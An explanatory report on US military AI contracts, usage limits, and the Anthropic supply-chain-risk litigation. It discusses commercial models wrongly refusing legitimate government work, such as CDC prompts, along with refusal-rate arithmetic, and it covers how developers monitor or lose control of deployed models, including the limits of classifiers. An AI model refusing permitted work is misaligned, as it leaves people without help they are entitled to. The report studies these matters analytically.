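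The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN), a vehicle-mounted station, connects to the same network. It collects images and intercepted signals from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors, and uses AI to suggest targets. Palantir won the prototype contract over RTX in 2024. On 1 September 2026 the Army ordered eight more vehicles for $192 million, with $127 million going to Palantir and $65 million to Anduril, Lawrence reports. Anduril makes the hardware, and L3Harris, a much older defence contractor, works alongside Palantir.

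Officials have described TITAN's AI as filtering sensor data and combining different kinds of intelligence, neither of which requires a language model. Their account of human control is less clear. Major Dell Barnes, a product manager, said that there would always be a human "on the loop" and that an analyst would always approve each target before it went to the units that could strike it. But a human "on the loop" usually supervises a system that carries on unless somebody steps in, so a target would go through if the analyst was busy or unsure, whereas an approval requirement would hold it back.

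## What do the contracts allow, and who can enforce their limits?

When the Army requires an analyst to approve every target, it can discipline anyone who ignores the rule. A model developer has no such authority over soldiers, so it can limit how they use its model only through the technology or a contract. That contract may be with another company rather than the military. Most of these contracts are secret, but lawsuits and company statements revealed some of their terms in 2026.

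### The July 2025 agreements

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were for prototypes, each worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's digital and AI office said the companies would develop agentic workflows (CDAO, 2025). Its head, Doug Matty, mentioned combat, intelligence and business systems, but Albon noted that the Pentagon did not specify any missions.

The Intercept and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the company to share information. Anthropic said it would build working prototypes on the Pentagon's data,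 according to Built In's *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*.

The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that new capabilities would not surprise the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest and said independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon relies on these forecasts alone. The forecasts could still be useful alongside independent tests, because developers know things about their unreleased models that no outside assessor can.

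An amendment to OpenAI's agreement, dated 27 February 2026, provides for the closest cooperation. OpenAI was to place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. These engineers could work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told Biddle that such close integration casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on military use.

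The government blacked out much of the material, including the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI amendment. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, but only OpenAI's documents include an agreement for classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies, so Google or xAI may have an oversight section that the government has not yet released.

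### The "any lawful use" instruction

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy requiring an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Lawyers writing on LexBlog took this to mean that suppliers' usage policies should add no constraints beyond those in statute. The Pentagon had not yet published the clause's wording.

The Pentagon had made this demand before the memorandum. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The proposed term covered the department's contractors and subcontractors as well as its own staff, so a company building software around a model would have had the same freedom to use it as the military.

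The Pentagon mainly argues that a private company should not be able to veto a military operation. Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly wait for an answer during an operation. However, the judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the limits in its usage policy.

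Anthropic's main argument, which it made to the Pentagon, is that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The government can already buy location and browsing records from commercial brokers. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged buying Americans' phone-location data without warrants, a practice its lawyers had approved. Until recently, the labour involved limited what an agency could do with such records. An analyst who spent one minute on each of a million people would need about eight working years, whereas many copies of a language model working in parallel could finish in a day or less. The same lawful purchase would therefore have a much greater effect on privacy.

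The law also leaves a lot of room for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The directive is department policy, so the department can rewrite it.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's clause allowing use "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI accepted the clause but added exceptions. It also announced three "red lines": no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

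OpenAI's published contract language is narrower than those red lines. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of those requires human control, the ban does not apply. The limit on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

OpenAI says that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not gain new permissions by changing its rules. But in the published excerpt, only Directive 3000.09 has a date, so a government lawyer could argue that "applicable law" and "Department policy" mean whatever version is in force.

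The surveillance terms changed within days. The first version mentioned only "private information", so it did not stop the military from using personal data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained. After public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework the terms, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 March OpenAI announced a new clause that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home. A second sentence extends the ban to deliberate tracking with commercially acquired data.

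Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that "intentionally" was a "get out of jail free card". Intelligence agencies have long argued that they may lawfully collect Americans' messages while spying on foreigners, which they call "incidental" collection. An agency could make the same argument about a search run through a language model. Some allowance for accidents is reasonable, since a model that reads foreign messages will inevitably come across some from Americans. But the contract could still have required staff to delete those messages, and the published text does not.

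Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, pointed out that the clause does not define "surveillance". He doubted that the Pentagon would apply the word to compiling dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not neutral, but anyone can check the published wording for a definition.

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the clauses the company quoted do not include this promise. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could settle what it covers. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, replied to a similar request by saying she was not obliged to share contract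 language.

The Pentagon's lawyers will usually interpret these terms first, because they advise the people using the model. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that Hegseth would have the final say over how the department used the technology. OpenAI can object, and says it could terminate the contract if the government breached its terms.

### Google and the other suppliers

Other companies have published much less. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks. DW listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, SpaceX (xAI's parent company) and Reflection, a startup that develops open models. Oracle brought the total to eight, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals*.

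The Pentagon's announcement gave the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumed that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. That is plausible because OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer. However, the agreements appear to differ. One supplier, which SecurityWeek did not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some companies had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one.

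| Supplier | Permitted use | Published exceptions | Who interprets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Uses listed in a special policy, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic set the policy but could not see how the Pentagon applied it |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Intentional domestic surveillance; autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a human | The Pentagon first; OpenAI can object or terminate |
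| Google | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's words | None published | Not public; a former researcher said Google seemed to have no veto |
| The six others | "Lawful operational use", in the Pentagon's words | None published by name; one unnamed supplier cites human oversight | Not public |

Anthropic's policy was already more permissive than the company's public reputation suggests. In 2024, the company made exceptions for government customers but still banned malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations.

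The same model may also come under different terms on different networks. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that OpenAI's and xAI's models joined Google's on GenAI.mil on 31 August. That portal is for unclassified work, and classified systems have different suppliers and deployment methods. A soldier who uses Gemini on both kinds of network cannot assume the same rules apply.

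### How a limit passes from developer to soldier

A developer that sells through another company depends on a "flow-down" clause, in which the prime contractor copies the developer's condition into its own contract with the military. Anthropic had roughly this arrangement with the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon.

Suppose a developer forbids using its model to track people inside the United States. A software company licenses the model, builds it into a mapping platform and sells the platform to the Army. A security unit at a base in Texas has bought phone-location data and wants the model to list people who have repeatedly stopped near the fence. The unit's lawyer decides the search is legal.

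If the software company copied the ban into its Army contract, the search would break that contract. The commander could ask for an exception, use another model, or run the search anyway and risk a dispute. The software company could complain to the Army, and the developer could press the software company to do so.

If the Army contract instead allows "any lawful use", the unit has broken no promise. The software company has made conflicting promises to the developer and the Army. The developer could seek damages from the software company or end the company's licence, but it generally could not bring a contract claim against the Army, because the two have no contract.

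In both cases, somebody has to notice the search first. The question and answer are on the Army's network, which the developer cannot access. The software company's support engineers might see a record of the search, but they could not share classified details with developer staff who lacked clearance. They would also have little reason to look for violations, since the Army is their customer and the platform can use another developer's model.

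The January instruction makes such conflicts less likely in one respect. A prime contractor that must promise the Pentagon "any lawful use" will prefer a model that comes with the same permission. The terms then match at every level of the contracting chain because the developer has given up its extra limits.

Asking how a model is used can be awkward for its developer. According to the court order, an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael later cited this as a sign of the company's hostility, saying that the terms of the prime contractor's agreement clearly permitted the use. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the model's reliability, the law or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the operation, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company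 had no objection. A developer that cannot see how the military uses its model has few ways to find out except by asking, and it may lose even that source of information if asking risks losing the customer.

### Who owns the data and the fine-tuned model?

Even when a contract permits the Pentagon to use a model, intellectual property terms determine who may modify it, keep it or give it to a competing supplier. The Pentagon tried to standardise these terms in a guide for its contracting officers in August 2025. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the department wants rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives. Its usual rights cover the information needed for operation, maintenance, installation and training, but not for upgrades.

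In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon's lack of rights to technical data had limited its plans for maintaining the C-17 transport and the F-22 fighter. A similar problem arises with language models, but the missing information, which includes training data and methods, is harder to obtain because developers guard it closely from competitors.

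Under the Pentagon's standard rules, its rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for everything, it normally gets unlimited rights. If the costs were shared, it usually gets rights for government purposes, and if a company paid for everything, it gets much narrower rights. For commercial software, the government generally accepts the seller's ordinary licence unless the two sides negotiate other terms. A leading language model counts as commercial software, but a prototype built around it for the military may not. Deals known as "other transaction agreements" can depart from all these rules.

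If the Navy pays a developer to fine-tune a closed model on 20,000 maintenance reports, the developer still owns the original weights and the Navy still owns its reports, but the contract has to specify who owns the changes to the model. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a separate, much smaller file. Even if the Navy owned that file, it might be unable to use it after its licence for the original model expired.

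The Navy could use the reports to fine-tune another company's model, although it would have to pay for the work and test the result again. An open-weight model gives the Navy a stronger position, because it can keep both the original and the modified weights for as long as the licence allows. Palantir made ownership of the modified model part of its offer to government agencies that use NVIDIA's Nemotron.

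Trope calls the Pentagon's overall strategy "conflicted". The 2025 guide advised officials to plan for the rights they would need, but within five months the department was making threats in its dispute with Anthropic. That dispute was also about how a system may be used, including for surveillance, which is a separate question from who may repair and upgrade it. A contract can allow one and restrict the other.

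### A copy the developer cannot reach

Anthropic's lawsuit produced the clearest evidence of what a supplier can enforce. In a memorandum dated 2 March 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it lacked the access to do either to an installed copy of Claude Gov, and the government did not rebut it.

In August the judge therefore described the usage policy as a "purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Neither side disputed the facts about access, so those facts are stronger evidence than either side's public statements. They also weaken the fear of a corporate "off switch", at least for this type of installation, because Anthropic could decline to supply the next version but the existing copy would keep working.

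The lack of access limits what the company knows as well as what it can do. Biddle writes that Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and that Amodei said he did not know.

Contract law only modestly helps a supplier enforce a contract's limits. Many government contracts include a disputes clause that requires the company to keep working while officials, a board or a court decide its claim. Trope notes that commercial contracts rarely require this. A company that stops work anyway risks breaching the contract and damaging the performance record that officials check before awarding new ones. OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement over a violation "as with any contract", but ordinary government contracts make that difficult. Because its agreement grew out of a prototype deal, OpenAI may have negotiated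 better termination rights, but it would still need to learn of the violation to use them.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: its training, programs that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. The monitoring program in Claude Gov cannot intervene. But training changes the model's weights, so a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on a network its developer cannot reach. The military therefore has a strong interest in how often a model refuses, as does a developer that wants its limits to hold.

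Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one of the released documents called for a custom version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The clause is in an expanded version of the July 2025 agreement labelled P00003. Both sides accepted an expanded P00003 in a separate signed document dated 6 February 2026.

OpenAI denies accepting the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released text appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the language before signing. The Pentagon also says the clause is not in the final agreement.

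The government's handling of the documents left it unclear which version of the contract was signed. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, then suggested that the released files had been mixed up with the signed contract.

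The signed page of 6 February shows that the parties agreed to a version called P00003, but not that this version contained the disputed words, because drafts often keep the same number as a contract changes. However, the lawyer's first answer directly addressed the question at issue. Only the full executed text would settle the matter. The Intercept disclosed in its reporting that it is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

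Other OpenAI statements are consistent with its denial. On 27 February Altman told employees that the government would not force the company to make a model perform a task it had refused, according to Fortune (2026). The next day, the company said it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. But both statements came after the February signing, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI had accepted earlier that month.

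The clause's requirements matter even if the Pentagon only proposed it. Ordinary commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, found that Claude rejected some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Military medics could easily have the same problem when they ask about treating nerve-agent injuries.

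If a unit sends 10,000 requests, ten of which the contract forbids, a model that refuses those ten and 200 legitimate ones has a refusal rate of 2.1 per cent. Better training could remove the 200 mistaken refusals and reduce the rate to 0.1 per cent, with the model still refusing all ten forbidden requests. To go lower, the model would have to carry out some of those ten. The phrase "minimal refusal rates" could describe either result. A more careful clause would require separate measurement of mistaken refusals and state which requests the model must still refuse.

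### Open weights and cloud services

A developer has the least control over an open-weight model, because the military can fine-tune its own copy to refuse fewer requests without the developer finding out. The licence may forbid certain uses, but it has the same weakness as Anthropic's usage policy.

OpenAI said it would offer its models for classified work only through the cloud, run its own safety programs alongside them and involve cleared staff. The safety programs include classifiers, which are meant to detect forbidden requests and answers. The company said it could update these classifiers and independently verify that nobody was crossing its red lines. If the system works that way, OpenAI has some power to see and stop misuse, which Anthropic lacks with Claude Gov. In an internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater".

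Neither company is a disinterested judge, but classifiers do have an inherent weakness. An analyst's request for a summary of the movements of 40 phones would look much the same whether the phones belonged to foreign soldiers or American protesters. To tell them apart, a classifier needs information about the people and the purpose of the search, which is in the military's records. The cleared staff could investigate, but The Intercept pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how they would oversee a department with more than two million service members. The government blacked out the section of the contract most likely to contain that explanation.

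OpenAI also argued that a cloud-only system could not power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the weapon. Cloud-only deployment is a useful barrier for a missile or drone that must work without a radio link. The argument is less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, since a model in a data centre could send it instructions.

| How the military gets the model | Can the supplier see its use? | Can the supplier stop it? |
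|---|---|---|
| Closed model installed on a military network, as with Claude Gov | No | No; it can only withhold a replacement |
| Closed model in the cloud with the developer's own safeguards, as OpenAI describes | Partly, through classifiers and cleared staff | Probably, if it keeps control of the service |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | No | No |
| General cloud storage and computing | Usually accounts and volumes, not content | Yes, by disabling the service |

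Microsoft used the power in the last row of the table in 2025. On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft ordered a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms of service prohibited using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

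Smith said that the review respected the customer's privacy and relied on Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the press account, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft did not read the recordings. A cloud provider can therefore check an allegation to some extent without looking at the customer's data, but in this case journalists with inside sources had to raise it first. Fifty days passed between the press report and the announcement.

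The unit was also using ordinary commercial data centres, where Microsoft could turn off individual subscriptions. A company that supplies software to an air-gapped military network could not do this. The withdrawal was limited, since Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that it had planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud.

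## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

Anthropic declined to widen what the Pentagon could do with Claude and offered to help move the work to another supplier. It did not switch off any services, whereas Microsoft did so for a customer it believed had broken its rules. The Pentagon then told every company that sells to the military to stop doing business with Anthropic, so the dispute also tested Anthropic's partners. Two courts have since ruled on the dispute, a month apart, with opposite results.

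### Three months of talks

Anthropic would not permit the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In lethal autonomous warfare, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Claude could identify a military target, decide that it met the conditions for an attack, and launch the strike by itself.

Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had always contained both limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. While they were in force, a Pentagon security agency vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it to support Top Secret projects.

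When the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses" in the autumn of 2025, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. From 4 December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon exchanged emails and draft contract language about them.

Amodei gave mainly practical reasons. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that in surveillance it might gather more about Americans than the user intended. In January he told Michael that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs operations. A better model could in principle overcome these objections. But Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", an objection that no improvement in Claude would remove.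 The Pentagon therefore had some reason to think the disagreement was permanent.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that using Claude was dangerous and the second that the Pentagon needed it.

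Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### From a boycott to a designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

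Taken literally, this order reached far beyond weapons. A company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to answer customer emails. Amazon, which sells computing to the Pentagon and offers Claude on its cloud, would have had to stop doing one or the other. Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* treated the statement as a decision already made. But in court the government conceded that no statute authorised such a boycott, and asked the judge to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote.

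The formal designation of 3 March was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from supplying certain Pentagon technology, as a contractor or subcontractor, and did not mention companies' private business. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which led to two lawsuits.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 Senate proposal to protect Pentagon networks from attack | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
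| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Reach | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons | Covered information technology in the agency's contracts and subcontracts |
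| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

The talks continued after the designation. On 4 March, a day later, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into their contracts with defence companies. Yet by April the White House was discussing collaboration on Mythos, Anthropic's new model. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use it.

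### A question to a partner

Michael set out the government's reasons for the designation in four pages written on 2 March, while he was also the Pentagon's negotiator. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its restrictions, again when it supposedly asked for a role in approving operations, and again when it argued its case in the press. According to Michael, it rose a final time when Anthropic's leaders, during active operations, questioned a use of Claude that their contract with "our Prime contractor" clearly permitted.

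An Anthropic executive had to ask the company's partner, a software vendor, about Claude's use. The court order names neither the executive nor the vendor. The Pentagon presumably learned of the question from the vendor. Such a company depends on the developer for a model and on the Pentagon for revenue, so it has a strong incentive to report anything that might make the model look unreliable.

Anthropic replied that it had never objected to any particular military operation, including this one, or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

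The two courts described the episode differently. Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation. The D.C. Circuit's majority called it a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual limits barred the use of Claude in an operation already under way, which left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The difference matters because any commander would worry if a supplier said its contract forbade an operation in progress, whereas a supplier that asks whether its model can handle a task is being careful.

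### How the contractors reacted

The Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin about their reliance on Claude. Lockheed said it did not depend on any single model vendor, which fits its agreements with several other developers. Some defence startups dropped Claude before any court had ruled.

Contractors had little reason to wait, because a startup with one important customer cannot easily sue that customer, and replacing Claude with a competing model was usually cheaper than losing a contract. Lin also pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's order quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms advised contractors that it might be best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

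The effects spread beyond the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. State Department staff received internal instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons told its teams to pause any agency-funded work that used Claude.

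Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was suing over its losses and so had an interest in a high figure, but the government did not rebut the estimate. Even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the maximum value of Anthropic's own Pentagon agreement, so the Pentagon's leverage came mainly from the other companies that wanted to keep selling to the military.

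Trade associations for government contractors supported Anthropic in court. They reported "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said their members had no clear guidance about products that already contained work done with Claude. That problem is harder than removing a chatbot. If a programmer used Claude to write part of a logistics system two years ago, the code contains no part of the model, and the company might not know which code to examine. The associations also feared that the government could treat their members the same way without findings or a hearing. TechNet and three other technology associations also filed a separate *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) in the Washington case.

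ACT (2026), an association representing small software suppliers, argued that the ban would burden them heavily. A large prime contractor can keep separate tools for military and other work, but a company with 20 employees would probably choose a single model that all its customers accept.

### California: retaliation and an unlawful designation

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. Her injunction neither required the Pentagon to use Claude nor stopped it from moving to other suppliers. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

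She first found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment protects public criticism of the government, including criticism arising from contract negotiations. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance", ideology and rhetoric in the posts that imposed the measures, and Michael's memorandum cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The limits themselves had caused no alarm for two years, and nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public.

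The designation also failed under the 2010 law. The law refers to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, which Lin read as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Michael's main fear, that the company might disable Claude during an operation, had proved unfounded because Anthropic cannot access an installed copy. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, but the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. Government lawyers accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

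Lin also found procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain this to Congress. Hegseth asserted this in his letters to Congress but didn't discuss any alternative. Under Pentagon regulations, the undersecretary for intelligence is supposed to write the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it. Anthropic also had no chance to answer the factual claims before the punishment took effect, which violated its right to due process.

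Lin ruled for the government on some points, rejecting the claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers and dismissing claims against agencies that had not taken part or had taken only interim steps.

### Washington: a risk without hostile intent

On 8 April, three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued, The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore stayed in force while Lin's injunction blocked the parallel designation.

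The same judges heard the full case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, thought AI's unpredictability might justify the Pentagon's concern. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box". That description is fair, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, so it cannot by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded one supplier.

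On 25 September Katsas, joined by Rao, upheld the exclusion. The 2018 law refers to "any person" where the older one refers to an "adversary", and it covers attempts to "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, neither word implies a bad motive. For the majority, what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

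The majority then pointed to the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude through training, which had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. This argument avoids the flaw that defeated the government's case in California, because it concerns what Anthropic does before delivery. But the refusals that the government cited in California came from the commercial Claude at a public health agency, not from the military's version, which weakens the argument.

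Katsas also rejected the claim of retaliation, and Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. Katsas called some of Hegseth's language "pungent" but considered the dispute essentially contractual.

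On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to respond afterwards. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that the formal determination, dated 3 March, did not reach the company until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Congress had aimed the 2018 law at "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She thought Anthropic's open contract terms did not fit that description, so the law did not authorise the exclusion and she did not need to decide the free speech claim. She also objected that, under the majority's definitions, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

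CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case and shares Henderson's concern. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The majority's best reply is that the two statutes differ, since Congress had the word "adversary" available in 2018 and did not use it. Henderson's best reply is that "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and readers normally take a general term at the end of a list to cover things like those before it.

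### Can both rulings be right?

The two courts' rulings can be reconciled on the statutes, since the two laws use different words. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because the courts disagreed on whether the government had acted in response to Anthropic's speech or to its refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

The sequence of events does not show whether the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, since it demanded a contract term and did not ask for silence. The boycott supports Lin's view, since a government that only wanted a model without restrictions would not have needed to stop a boot manufacturer from using Claude. Lin also noted the government's argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, which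 implied that signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

A judge could accept both explanations by applying them to different measures. Anthropic's refusal to accept the term may explain its exclusion from military systems, which was all the D.C. Circuit reviewed, while hostility to the company's views may explain the wider campaign. Some conflict remains, because Lin found retaliation in the narrower designation as well.

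### What a contractor may now do with Claude

Suppose a software company uses Claude in a maintenance system for the Air Force, a forms assistant for a civilian agency, and its own customer service. The rulings affect each use differently.

| Use of Claude | Hegseth's order of 27 February | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force maintenance system | Forbidden | Removes the ban under the 2010 law | Leaves the ban under the 2018 law in force |
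| Civilian agency's forms assistant | Forbidden | Blocks agencies from carrying out Trump's order | Does not extend the Pentagon's exclusion to other agencies |
| The company's own customer service | Forbidden | Strikes down the boycott | Does not revive it |

In practice, the company has to remove Claude from the Air Force system. It may keep the other two uses, although a civilian agency can still choose a different model for ordinary reasons.

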